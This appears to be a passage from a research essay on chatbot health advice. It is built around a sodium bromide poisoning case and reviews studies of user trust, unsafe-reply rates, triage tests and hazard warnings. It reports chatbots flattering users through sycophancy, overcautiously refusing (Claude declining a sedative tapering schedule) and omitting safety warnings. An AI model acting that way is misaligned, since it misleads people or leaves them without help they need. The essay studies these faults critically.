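*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) proposes a remedy in which people judge a clarifying question by the final answer it leads to. If the question ties with a direct answer, the direct answer wins, so that models don't learn to ask needlessly. That rule is sensible, but it would probably not have helped with bromide. If 1% of people have a dietary purpose, as in the invented example, five raters have a 95% chance of including none of them. In that case, all five would be satisfied either way, and the model would learn from the tie not to ask.

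Raters also tend to like replies that agree with them. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* cites Sharma and colleagues, who found sycophancy in five commercial assistants across four kinds of task and concluded that training probably caused it. Sambara and colleagues add that the person judging the reply is often the person who asked the question, and may not welcome a correction.

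Safety training can have the opposite effect. Gringras argues that if developers penalise harmful statements heavily and omissions hardly at all, refusing becomes the safest reply for the model to learn. Both pressures can affect the same chatbot, which may then say too little about a sedative and too much about an industrial salt. Training a model to challenge more premises is also risky. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that when models check premises poorly, their answers to ordinary questions get worse.

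### What a search summary cuts

An AI search summary can omit context that the original page supplied. The overviews that Agnoli and colleagues collected averaged 283 words, and those with citations cited 8.5 sources on average, which leaves about 33 words per source. Suppose a page headed "Spa and pool supplies" says that sodium bromide can replace a chloride salt and must not be swallowed. A summary could repeat that sodium bromide can replace the salt but omit the warning and the heading.

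Experiments on summaries show that this kind of loss is common. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Three of the models stated the findings more broadly than the originals did in 26 to 73% of cases, and most of the ten did so even when told to be accurate. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that shortening transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos tended to remove the speakers' casual expressions of doubt.

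Summaries can also add claims that aren't in their sources. Agnoli and colleagues estimate that the cited pages supported only 57% of the statements attached to them. One overview's advice to a parent, to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, appeared in none of the pages it cited.

A model that follows its sources faithfully can still go wrong if the sources are bad. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) replaced the treatments in reports of real clinical trials with other things, including heroin and mustard gas, and asked nine models how the treatment had affected patients. The models mostly answered as if the treatment were genuine. Even with a prompt that encouraged scepticism, the substitutions raised the share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points in every model. The test is a little unfair, because the models had to work from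 the studies provided, as researchers usually want them to, but models that summarise search results have much the same task.

Retrieving documents can help when the documents are good. In Wu and colleagues' test, the four systems with the fewest severe errors were clinical tools that search for medical sources before they answer.

### How much the user's wording explains

A rival explanation is that the user is mostly responsible, because he asks a poor question and then reads only the part of the answer he wants. There is good evidence that wording matters. Gringras's patients and doctors got different replies to much the same problem. In Wu and colleagues' test, every model did worse when physicians changed details of a case that did not affect the right treatment. *IatroBench* also cites a randomised trial in which models working alone identified the medical condition 95% of the time,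 but people who used them did no better than a control group.

Selective reading could also have contributed to the bromide case, if ChatGPT did connect the swap with cleaning and the man ignored it.

But wording does not explain every omission. Hu and colleagues compared positive, neutral and negative versions of the same kinds of question, such as whether something is safe or unsafe in pregnancy. They found no evidence that the slant of a question carried over into Google's answer. Safeguards were scarce throughout, so even a user who asked neutrally would usually have received none. Long conversations may differ from these short searches, because the user has more chances to steer the reply.

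The form of the reply also affects how people read it. A correction that takes up a twentieth of an answer is easy to miss. In an experiment with 180 people, *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that clarifying questions made users more satisfied, but also led them to spend less time checking the answers and accept more of the wrong ones.

The wording of the chloride question probably determines whether the reply mentions bromide. But the user would add "in my diet" only if he suspected that the answer is different for food. A man who thinks he has found a simple chemical swap has no reason to suspect that, so the reply has to raise the possibility.

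## Why people act on a chatbot's advice

A chatbot reply that names bromide as a replacement for chloride causes harm only if somebody eats bromide because of it. Researchers can't ethically test whether people would follow such advice, so they ask volunteers to read medical answers and say what they would do, or to play the part of a patient. Surveys cover what people actually did, but they rely on respondents' memory and honesty.

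### Telling good answers from bad

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had a language model answer 150 questions that patients had posted on HealthTap, a website where registered doctors reply. Four physicians rated 56% of the model's answers as high in accuracy and 44% as low. In each of three experiments, 100 members of the public then read a mixture of doctors' answers, high-accuracy AI answers and low-accuracy AI answers.

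In the first experiment, people guessed correctly about half the time whether a doctor or a machine had written an answer, no better than chance. In the second, they did not know the source and rated how likely they would be to follow the advice, from 1 to 5. Doctors' answers averaged 3.68, accurate AI answers 4.00 and inaccurate ones 3.85, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. People therefore said they were about as likely to follow inaccurate AI advice as accurate advice. They also said they would be fairly likely to seek medical attention afterwards, which would catch some mistakes.

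The "low accuracy" group was broad and could include an answer that three of the four physicians marked "maybe." The comparison with doctors also favored the AI answers, because the doctors' answers were short forum replies that readers found harder to understand than either kind of AI answer. One reply began by correcting the patient's idea of what a pacemaker does.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured more directly how well readers judge answers. They showed each of 301 Americans 40 answers to exam and trivia questions and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They also recorded the probability the model had assigned to each answer, which chatbots don't normally display. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the model's probability was higher for the right answer about 75 to 78% of the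 time. The readers' estimates were higher for the right answer only 59 or 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Steyvers and colleagues then had the models rewrite their explanations at different lengths and degrees of certainty. Readers were more confident in answers that began "I am sure" than in those that began "I am not sure", and more confident in long explanations than in short ones (about 115 words versus 34 for one model). But the extra words did not help them pick out the right answers: they scored 54% on the same measure with long explanations and 57% with none. Readers' judgement improved when the wording matched the model's confidence.

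A paragraph explaining that bromine and chlorine are neighbours in the periodic table would probably persuade more people than the one-word answer "bromide", and every sentence in it could be true. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a study in which chatbot users stayed confident even when their accuracy was low, because the answers "sounded reasonable". It also cites an experiment in which people with access to AI checked medical answers less often and did worse.

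### Why good advice often failed to help

People can also fail to use correct advice. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports the randomised trial that *IatroBench* cites, in which 1,298 adults in Britain were asked to imagine themselves in medical situations at home. In one, a student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had in mind. Three groups each used a different chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

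Given the full description, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversations with participants, they named one in only 66 to 73%. Participants included one in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers, which was worse than the control group. So the chatbot never mentioned a relevant condition in nearly a third of the conversations, and in about half of the rest, the participant left it out of the final answer.

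Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely to find out why. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important symptoms, and only seven of those participants mentioned more later. A doctor would have asked about them, because patients often don't know which symptoms matter. The models' advice could also be inconsistent. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

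The chatbots mixed correct conditions with wrong ones. They suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and about a third were correct. Of the conditions the participants listed themselves, 39% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. One participant explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

The models did less well at recommending a course of action, and were right in 56% of cases even when tested without a human. Participants using chatbots were right in at most 44% of cases, about the same as the control group. These models date from 2024, and newer ones have more medical knowledge. Bean and colleagues doubt that this alone will help, because participants mainly had trouble giving the chatbot information and getting information from it.

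Participants in Shekar and colleagues' study were too willing to follow bad advice, while many in Bean and colleagues' study disregarded good advice. Both results make sense if people are poor at telling good advice from bad. Making everyone more suspicious would then lead fewer people to follow bad advice but more to disregard good advice. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, found something similar among 500 people. People with the least understanding of language models trusted them most for health information. A fuller explanation of the risks lowered trust more than a standard disclaimer did, but it did not make people surer about when to rely on a chatbot.

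KFF (2026), an American health policy organisation, found in May that 69% of people who ask AI about health at least monthly were confident they could tell true information from false in its answers.

### When nobody corrects the mistake

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn from experience how far to trust a chatbot, using questions on subjects such as physics and probability. Participants answered 30 questions, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. Some participants had an assistant that was always right at first, and others had one that was always wrong.

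When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation, people followed the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the unreliable assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%. Trust tended to start high and fell only when people saw mistakes.

Feedback helped less with questions that people found hard. In one experiment, the last conversation was about a question the participant had been very unsure of. An assistant that had just been wrong four times in a row, with the correct answer shown each time, still persuaded 61% of participants to switch answers, when about 40% would have switched by chance. That matters because people usually ask chatbots about things they don't know. The experiment probably exaggerates the effect, since the assistant had instructions to be as persuasive as possible and the participants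 had nothing at stake.

Jones and colleagues mention diet as a subject on which feedback may come late, as it does with sodium bromide.

### Cost, privacy and the wish to be right

KFF reported in June 2026 that 29% of American adults ask AI about health at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. In an earlier poll, in February and March 2026, KFF asked people who had done so in the past year why they did. Wanting quick information was a major reason for 65%, and 36% felt more comfortable looking things up privately. About a fifth could not afford to see a doctor or other provider, and nearly as many had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. Among users under 30, 38% had no regular provider or could not get an appointment.

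In the same poll, 77% of adults worried about what happens to medical information that people give to AI tools. Some people evidently find it easier to tell a chatbot about an embarrassing symptom than to tell a person, even if they don't trust the company that runs it with their information.

In *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, Raynes and Maese describe a survey of more than 5,500 American adults in late 2025. Of those who had asked AI about health in the past 30 days, 59% had asked about nutrition or exercise. Most used it alongside a doctor, but 14% said its advice had led them to skip a visit. Raynes and Maese put this at 14 million people, which looks too high, since they also report that only a quarter of adults have ever used AI for health. Fourteen per cent of that quarter would be about 9 million.

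Many people act on the advice without trusting it much. Only 4% of the recent users in that survey strongly trusted its accuracy, and about a third trusted it at all. KFF found that 69% of those who had used AI for physical health trusted it at least a fair amount, possibly because the other survey offered a neutral option. CP24's *Doctors warn against dangers of health misinformation from AI sources* (2026) reports that about half of people in Canada used AI for health information, but 27% trusted it to be accurate. People who can't afford a doctor may follow advice they only half believe because the alternative is no advice. In Raynes and Maese's survey, 32% of users with household incomes under $24,000 turned to AI because they could not pay for a visit, compared with 2% of those with incomes of $180,000 or more.

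The Canadian Medical Association's survey also found that people who followed AI health advice were five times as likely as others to report harm. *Using AI for self-care often leads to harm* (Canadian Healthcare Technology, 2026) presents the harm as a result of using AI, but the survey can't show that the advice caused it. People who look for treatment advice are more often already ill, so they have more symptoms to report.

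There is less evidence about distrust of official advice. In the American survey, 21% of recent users turned to AI because a doctor or other provider had made them feel dismissed or ignored, which is a complaint about one encounter and not necessarily about medicine. Advice can also conflict with a person's convictions. The Star's *Should you take nutrition advice from a chatbot?* (2026) opens with Julie Bernstein, a 76-year-old who had been vegan for decades and was irritated when her doctor recommended chicken and steak. The man in the 2025 bromide case was dissatisfied because the advice he found covered sodium, while he wanted to avoid chloride.

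Someone who already has a theory may want the chatbot to confirm it. In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to read about a patient's symptoms and choose one of three diagnoses. The participants then heard a recorded AI recommendation that agreed or disagreed with their choice, and could choose again. They changed their diagnosis 45.7% of the time when the AI disagreed, compared with 1.2% when it agreed. Their confidence rose after agreement and barely changed after disagreement. The researchers did not score any diagnosis as correct, so agreement made people more confident without giving them evidence that they were right.

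The 45.7% figure is fairly encouraging, since it suggests a chatbot can talk many people out of an idea if it disagrees. But the patients were invented, and a man who has built a diet around his theory would probably be harder to persuade. Chatbots also don't reliably disagree, as the tests with false premises and insistent patients showed.

### Druggists, testimonials and chatbots

Buyers of patent medicines trusted sellers partly because they seemed to be experts, which is also one reason people trust chatbots. A druggist handled medicines all day, and a company could put a doctor's name on the bottle. A chatbot has no shop or title, so it seems expert mostly because of how it writes. In Shekar and colleagues' third experiment, labels attributing an answer to a doctor or an AI generally made little difference, although people trusted accurate AI answers more when they thought a doctor had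 written them.

Jones and colleagues found that people sided with a reliable or partly reliable AI adviser 83% of the time and with a human adviser 65% of the time. The human advisers were other participants, so the result doesn't show that people would prefer a chatbot to a druggist.

Bromide, sold as a remedy for nerves, also calmed people quickly, and the relief seemed to prove the seller right. A chatbot can offer quick relief from uncertainty, which may be part of what the 65% in KFF's poll wanted. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), a study in urban India, found that people expected medical advice to end in a treatment. They saw advice to rest as doing nothing, and one asked why anyone would take time off work to see a doctor who prescribed no tablet. A druggist's customer with the same expectation would have been more satisfied with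 a remedy than with advice to rest. A chatbot that names a substitute for chloride may please its user in the same way. However, Zheng and colleagues' users liked being asked clarifying questions.

The comparison is closest when harm is slow to appear, because neither a buyer of bromide remedies nor the man in the 2025 case would have had much early warning. The man was not looking for a sedative and may have noticed no benefit, but he could have continued because nothing seemed wrong.

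The incentives differ greatly, however. Makers of patent medicines and the druggists who stocked them earned money from every bottle, which gave them a reason to play down the dangers. As far as anyone knows, OpenAI earned nothing from the man's sodium bromide. Chatbot companies want people to keep using their products, which can reward replies that please the user but gives the companies no reason to favour one chemical over another.

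Unlike a printed testimonial, a chatbot can answer follow-up questions at any hour. If the man had asked whether sodium bromide was safe to eat every day, it would probably have warned him. But someone who sees no danger is unlikely to ask, and a good druggist might have raised the subject without being asked.

Chatbots also give a lot of good advice. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected 15,555 real health conversations from users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, where a chatbot's advice is more likely to replace a doctor than supplement one. Another language model scored the replies for safety from 1 to 7. The median conversation scored 6 and the most common score was 7, although a substantial minority scored much lower.

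Someone who has had many useful answers from a chatbot has some reason to trust the next one. That experience is better evidence than a page of testimonials because it includes the failures the user noticed, though it leaves out any the user missed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one answer in 20 is unsafe and the user discovers the problem in a tenth of those cases. The user would then notice a bad answer once in every 200 questions, or about once every four years when asking one question a week.

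## How often chatbot health advice is unsafe

Measured rates of unsafe chatbot health advice range from about 5% to more than 50%. Much of that spread is due to the studies using different questions and definitions of "unsafe". Most of the studies also use questions that researchers wrote or selected, so they can't show how often ordinary users get bad advice.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella came closer by studying people's past conversations with ChatGPT. Between December 2025 and February 2026 they recruited 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through Clickworker, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Each user exported their whole chat history, and a program on their own computer removed names and email addresses before they uploaded it. This gave the researchers 202,590 conversations going back to December 2022. Language models helped sort them by subject,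 and 15,555 conversations, from 754 users, were about health.

These users aren't representative of their countries' populations. Four in five of those who discussed health were 35 or younger, and in India and Pakistan most were men. People with something embarrassing in their history may also have declined to take part. But the users had asked their questions for their own reasons, before they knew about the study.

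### How the scoring worked

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to score ChatGPT's replies, so that an OpenAI model would not be grading OpenAI's output. Gemini rated each reply from 1 to 7 on how likely the advice was to cause harm, how severe the harm could be, and how well warnings or referrals protected the reader. It then gave an overall score from 1 ("highly dangerous") to 7 ("exceptionally safe"). The researchers counted a score of 3 or below as high-risk.

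By that standard, 20.6% of health conversations in Nigeria were high-risk, 21.5% in India, 22.3% in Brazil and 26.3% in Pakistan. Only 4 to 6% got the lowest score. Conversations about a specific illness and its care were high-risk 40 to 48% of the time, compared with 8 to 12% for those asking for general health information. In every country, more than half of the people who had discussed health had at least one high-risk conversation.

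Each conversation received the score of its worst reply, so a high-risk score for one in five conversations does not mean that one in five replies was high-risk. If every reply had a 3% chance of a high-risk score, independently of the others, a conversation with eight replies would have a 22% chance of receiving one. The scoring rules also required Gemini to give an overall score of 2 or 3 if the harm could put someone in hospital, even when that harm was unlikely. Good safeguards could add only one point.

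One of the researchers read 100 conversations from each country and found a specific fault in all 128 that Gemini had rated high-risk. That is somewhat reassuring, but a reader who knows a conversation scored badly will probably find something wrong with it. The check also couldn't show how many dangerous replies Gemini had missed. A better test would have been to have a panel of physicians grade a sample without seeing Gemini's scores.

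### What the user had said before

Fasting is fairly safe for most healthy adults but can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella therefore had a language model compile a health profile of each user from their earlier conversations, and asked Gemini to score the replies again for that user. They could do this for 5,657 conversations from 427 users.

The share of high-risk conversations rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, depending on the country. About one in four conversations that had looked low-risk became high-risk. The rise was largest for fitness and lifestyle advice, which includes nutrition, at 26 to 30 points. In one case, ChatGPT had recommended heavy lifting to a user who wanted more muscle tone. Gemini scored the reply 6 at first, then 1 after it was given the information that the user had had surgery on the small intestine, which made a hernia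 more likely.

Some of the increase may come from the scoring method. The new instructions told Gemini to look for vulnerabilities and allowed it to deduct a point for very vulnerable users. That deduction can't explain the whole increase, because the scores for likelihood, severity and safeguards also got worse, and their instructions had not changed. But Gemini may rate answers as more dangerous just because it has read a list of someone's illnesses. Giving it a different person's profile would have tested this.

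It is also unclear how much ChatGPT was at fault, since it could not always see a user's earlier conversations when it replied. Still, given this result, a low rate of unsafe answers may be an underestimate if the study's graders were told nothing about the patient.

### Diet, remedies and missing warnings

Among the 128 high-risk conversations, 13 contained unsafe dietary advice, 11 recommended harmful self-treatment, 6 promoted pseudoscientific remedies and 9 lacked a necessary safety warning. A conversation could fall into more than one category. About 22% of all the health conversations were high-risk, so roughly 2% of the total probably contained unsafe dietary advice and 1.5% lacked a needed warning. Both estimates are rough because they rely on few cases and one person's reading.

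In one conversation, ChatGPT called a diet "balanced" and "high-protein" when it was dangerously low in calories and low in protein. In another, it offered to plan weight gain for a severely malnourished user without suggesting that they see a doctor. It endorsed a homemade spice mix for chronic rheumatism, suggested trying it for 8 to 12 weeks, and dropped its earlier advice to see a doctor.

The example most like the bromide case concerns paraquat, a highly toxic weedkiller. ChatGPT recommended it to an untrained user without mentioning its toxicity or protective equipment. The answer was correct for the stated purpose, as bromide was for a chemist. Here, though, that purpose meant the user would handle the poison, so ChatGPT had good reason to include a warning.

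### Whether newer models were riskier

Each donated conversation recorded which model had answered. The high-risk rate rose with each main model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, though GPT-4o and GPT-5 had almost the same rate. The smaller "mini" models did worse than the full-sized ones.

| Country | GPT-3.5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 10.9% | 28.9% | 13.8% |
| Brazil | 6.2% | 34.6% | 29.7% |
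| Nigeria | 4.6% | 30.4% | 10.0% |
| Pakistan | 22.2% | 37.1% | 23.7% |

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella report lower percentages for GPT-5.2 than for GPT-5.1 in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, though they describe GPT-5.2 as doing worse only in India and Nigeria. The smaller drops could be due to chance, because some countries had only a few dozen GPT-5.2 conversations.

One possible explanation for the rise is that people began to ask harder questions. Adjusting for country and broad type of question did not change the order of the models. Among 240 people who had taken health questions to both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the high-risk rate was 19.0% with GPT-5 and 27.8% with GPT-5.1, so the rise was not simply due to a change in who was asking. But "symptom questions" covers both a blocked nose and chest pain, and the same person may ask about more serious symptoms as they come to trust a chatbot.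 Newer models can also read a photographed laboratory report, which GPT-3.5 could not.

Longer conversations could explain much more of the difference between models. If every reply carries the same invented 3% risk, a conversation with four replies has an 11% chance of a high-risk score, and one with eleven replies has a 28% chance. Those figures are close to India's for GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.1. The researchers suggest that newer models may keep people talking longer, but they report no adjustment for conversation length.

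Gemini graded every model, so a change of judge can't explain the trend, though Gemini may have favoured the older models' style. The scoring instructions list advice to consult a professional as an example of negligible risk, so a model that said little else would score well. Such an answer might still leave the patient worse off, as in *IatroBench*, where Claude refused to give people a schedule for reducing their sedative.

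The researchers claim only that risk did not decline as ChatGPT improved, and the data support that for whole conversations. The data don't show that a single answer from GPT-5.1 was more dangerous than one from GPT-3.5. To find out, someone would have to give both models the same questions and have physicians grade the replies.

### What physicians found

In a study by Draelos and colleagues, physicians graded single replies without knowing which chatbot had written them. Of the four chatbots, Claude gave unsafe replies least often, 5% of the time, and GPT-4o and Llama gave them more than twice as often. The physicians rated a larger share of replies, from 22% for Claude to 43% for Llama, as "problematic", meaning worse than what a specialist would have written.

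The questions came from real web searches, but the researchers kept only those that asked for advice, because these had the most potential for harm. The rates would probably be lower across all health questions. Only one physician graded each question, so it is unknown how often a second would have agreed. One answer that worried the physicians told a person who wanted to lose weight in ten days to eat 500 to 750 fewer calories a day than they needed. Like Tessa's advice to Maxwell, the reply was risky because of who might be asking, and Llama had no way to tell who that was.

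The chatbots often failed on different questions. All four gave acceptable answers to 80 of the 222 questions, and all four failed on only nine. Asking a second chatbot might therefore expose some mistakes, but a user who got two different answers would still have to choose between them.

Harder questions produce higher rates of problematic answers. HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026) reports a February 2025 audit of five chatbots on topics including nutrition, cancer and stem cells. Two experts rated 49.6% of the answers problematic and 19.6% highly problematic. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* notes that the researchers used adversarial questions, which may have inflated the result.

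### The emergency test of ChatGPT Health

The best-known figure of 2026 comes from a team at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, which found that ChatGPT Health failed to recognise the urgency of 52% of emergencies. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the team wrote 60 medical scenarios and presented each in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race, their insurance and whether someone was playing down the symptoms. The team asked ChatGPT Health how soon each patient needed care. It handled strokes and severe allergic reactions well, but in an asthma case it described early signs of respiratory failure and still advised waiting.

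The 52% figure is based on only 64 of the 960 answers. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined the data and found that the figure covered only the four scenarios where the sole correct answer was to go to an emergency department immediately. Two described asthma attacks and two described diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. ChatGPT Health chose a less urgent option in 33 of the 64 answers, and 28 of those 33 were about asthma.

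Fraile Navarro and colleagues then gave one version of each scenario to six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. With the original instructions, the models understated the urgency of the four emergencies 17% of the time. When the researchers rewrote the scenarios in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, the figure was 50%. When they kept the patient's words but required a single-letter answer, it was 21%.

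The 50% failure rate makes the free answers look more alarming than they were. Every answer counted as a failure told the patient to be seen the same day, and often to go straight to an emergency department if a blood sugar reading was high. The graders had to fit this advice into one of four categories, and chose "within 24 to 48 hours". A physician who reviewed two of the answers considered them safe.

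Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health, so they haven't shown that it is safe. But their result does show that 52% is a poor estimate of how often it would mishandle a real emergency. OpenAI also told Pulse, a British publication for doctors, that the Mount Sinai test did not reflect typical use. This objection has some merit, because the test did not allow ChatGPT Health to ask questions.

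Digital Health Insights (2026) reports that ChatGPT Health also overestimated urgency, sending about 65% of the non-urgent cases to a doctor. Those mistakes would mostly waste patients' money and time.

### Later tests of diets, supplements and doses

The donated conversations end in February 2026. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues put 58 questions about vegetarian and vegan diets to five newer chatbots in May, for *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses* (2026). Five raters trained in clinical nutrition judged 47 of the 290 answers, or 16%, potentially harmful. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.4 Thinking, gave 7 of these answers, DeepSeek gave 6, and the Chinese chatbot Doubao gave 14.

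All 47 answers came from just 14 questions. Several questions concerned where to get vitamin B12, which the man in the 2025 bromide case lacked, or whether to get iodine from seaweed and selenium from Brazil nuts. Many answers were partly right. For example, Brazil nuts do supply selenium, but the amount varies greatly from nut to nut, and too much selenium is poisonous. As with bromide, the answers lacked information about dose and duration. However, the raters defined harm broadly, including any answer that could plausibly mislead someone.

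*Artificial intelligence diet plans underestimate nutrient intake compared to dietitians in adolescents* (Bilen, Kalkan and Yılmaz Önal, 2026) examined weight-loss plans that five chatbots wrote for imaginary 15-year-olds who were overweight or obese. The plans averaged 695 calories a day less than a dietitian's, a large gap for someone still growing. Part of the gap arose because the chatbots had been asked for weight loss, while the dietitian did not restrict calories for the overweight teenagers. The comparison also depends on one dietitian's menus.

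OpenAI's newer models approved fewer painkiller doses that broke label limits. Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Can I Take Another Dose?*, collected 230 questions about paracetamol and ibuprofen, most of them from Reddit. In 114 of these, the dose broke the limits on American labels. GPT-4o-mini approved 48% of these doses, GPT-5.4-mini 23% and GPT-5.6-terra 15%. GPT-4o-mini once allowed 2,000 milligrams of paracetamol twice a day because the daily total stayed within 4,000, although no single dose should exceed 1,000.

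Some of the improvement came from extra caution. GPT-5.6-terra correctly refused only 48% of the forbidden doses, and for most of the rest it replied that it needed more information. It also approved 51% of the allowed doses, compared with 88% for GPT-4o-mini. Still, someone deciding whether to take another tablet is much better off being asked an unnecessary question than being wrongly told that the dose is allowed.

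There is less evidence about poisons that aren't medicines. *A cross-sectional evaluation of Large Language Model answers to dental questions* found the most potential for harm in answers about home remedies, such as those for whitening teeth, because the models suggested substances that can damage teeth. *Comparative Accuracy of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Complex Toxic Exposures* (2026) gave seven models 25 difficult poisoning cases and describes the ability of language models to diagnose such cases as largely untested. Even a good diagnostic score would be weak evidence that a chatbot warns people before they swallow something.

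### From a risky answer to an injury

None of these studies counted injuries. The number of injuries depends on several further steps:

injuries = conversations × share with risky advice × share of users who follow it × share of followers it harms

Suppose that 220 of 1,000 conversations contain risky advice, a quarter of those users follow it, and one in 50 of those who follow it is harmed. The last two figures are invented, but with them the 220 risky conversations would lead to about one injury. OpenAI says that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health, according to Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* (2026). If one in five of them had a high-risk conversation and every such conversation led to an injury, there would be about 8 million injuries a day, which hospitals would almost certainly have noticed.

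The last share in the formula varies widely. One of the forbidden doses in Kousar and colleagues' test was 1,500 milligrams of paracetamol at once. That exceeds the limit on the label, but a single dose would almost certainly not harm a healthy adult. Someone who ate a few grams of sodium bromide once would probably be fine too, but if they kept eating it for three months they could become psychotic. A grader who reads a single answer can't tell how long the user will follow it.

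People use chatbots so much that even one injury per 100,000 conversations would be a serious problem. Researchers could not plausibly grade enough answers to detect a rate that low, so detecting it would require reports from hospitals and poison centres.

### Compared with what

Some of those injuries would have happened without a chatbot, so the useful comparison is with what the person would otherwise have done, whether that was searching the web, asking a friend, seeing a doctor or doing nothing.

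Few studies directly compare chatbots with other sources of health advice. In Bean and colleagues' trial, having a chatbot made little difference to how often people chose the right course of action, though the trial used models from 2024. Search is also changing, and Google's summaries have some of the same faults as chatbots.

Doctors make mistakes as well. Draelos and colleagues believe, without data, that physicians give unsafe answers far less than 5% of the time, because physicians know the patient and can see the records. In *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery*, a study of questions about weight-loss operations, 17% of experts' answers were incorrect, compared with 5% of chatbots'. Of the experts' answers, 10% were potentially harmful or misleading, compared with just under 3% of the chatbots'. ChatGPT 3.5, the model that had suggested bromide to Eichenberger and colleagues, got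 none wrong. The scoring counted an answer as incorrect if it left out key information, which would penalise an expert who wrote briefly. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji says human clinicians are still better at deciding how urgently real patients need care.

The evidence that chatbots have helped people consists mostly of anecdotes. Draelos and colleagues collected several from news reports and social media, including one in which ChatGPT sent a man with a dangerous breakdown of muscle tissue to an emergency department. They also mention an elderly man whose care was delayed because ChatGPT falsely reassured him during a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain. Rutgers Health's *When a pregnant woman accidentally took the wrong medicine* describes a chatbot that told the woman to call a poison control centre, where a specialist could assess her. These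 stories show that chatbots can help, but people who feel that a chatbot saved them are more likely to say so than people who never connected a chatbot with their illness.

Whether a chatbot's advice does more good than harm also depends on the question. Someone with chest pain and no doctor nearby may stay at home if they can't ask a chatbot, so even an imperfect answer could save their life. A person who wants to replace the chloride in his diet has no illness that needs treating, and without an answer he will probably just keep eating salt.

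## Warnings about hazardous substances, and the cost of false alarms

Eichenberger and colleagues asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride. The reply would have been much safer if it had added that sodium bromide is toxic when eaten. Such a statement is a hazard warning because it names the substance, the act and the danger. A general disclaimer, such as "I am an AI and this is not medical advice", describes only the chatbot. It applies equally to replies about harmless subjects, so the man could not have learned from it that anything was wrong with his plan.

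### How a warning could be built

A program that adds hazard warnings to a chatbot's replies would need to recognise a hazardous substance, recognise that somebody may swallow, inhale or mix it, look it up in a toxicology source, and state the danger and what to do. If each of these four steps worked 95% of the time, independently of the others, the program would miss nearly a fifth of the hazards (1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19%).

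In the bromide case, the user asks only about chloride and the chatbot's answer introduces bromide, so the program has to check the draft reply as well as the question. The program can also identify the wrong substance. Drummond's *Instead of AI, Try Poison Control* describes a man in Japan who grilled mushrooms he had foraged after an AI told him they were edible. He began vomiting within half an hour. A program that relied on the same identification would have looked up a harmless mushroom and found nothing to warn about.

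Recognising that somebody may eat the substance is harder, because a chemist and a dieter can type the same question. *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, from 2021, notes that targeted warnings depend on spotting unsafe questions, which is difficult because people's situations and intentions vary so much. It suggests that keeping track of a user's illnesses and medicines could help. This is consistent with Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's results, in which the grader found extra risks once it had health profiles. But the program could handle bromide without knowing anything about the user. It could add a warning whenever a reply offers an industrial chemical in place of something people commonly eat, although many chemists would then read a sentence they didn't need.

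The lookup can fail even when the source is accurate. Bromide has low acute toxicity, so a program would need to check the effects of repeated doses as well as a single dose. A program that looked up each drug separately could also miss the danger of combining them. Drummond also reports the death of a 19-year-old Californian who took kratom, a plant drug, with the sedative Xanax after ChatGPT had assured him that the mixture would ease his nausea. The mixture slowed his breathing.

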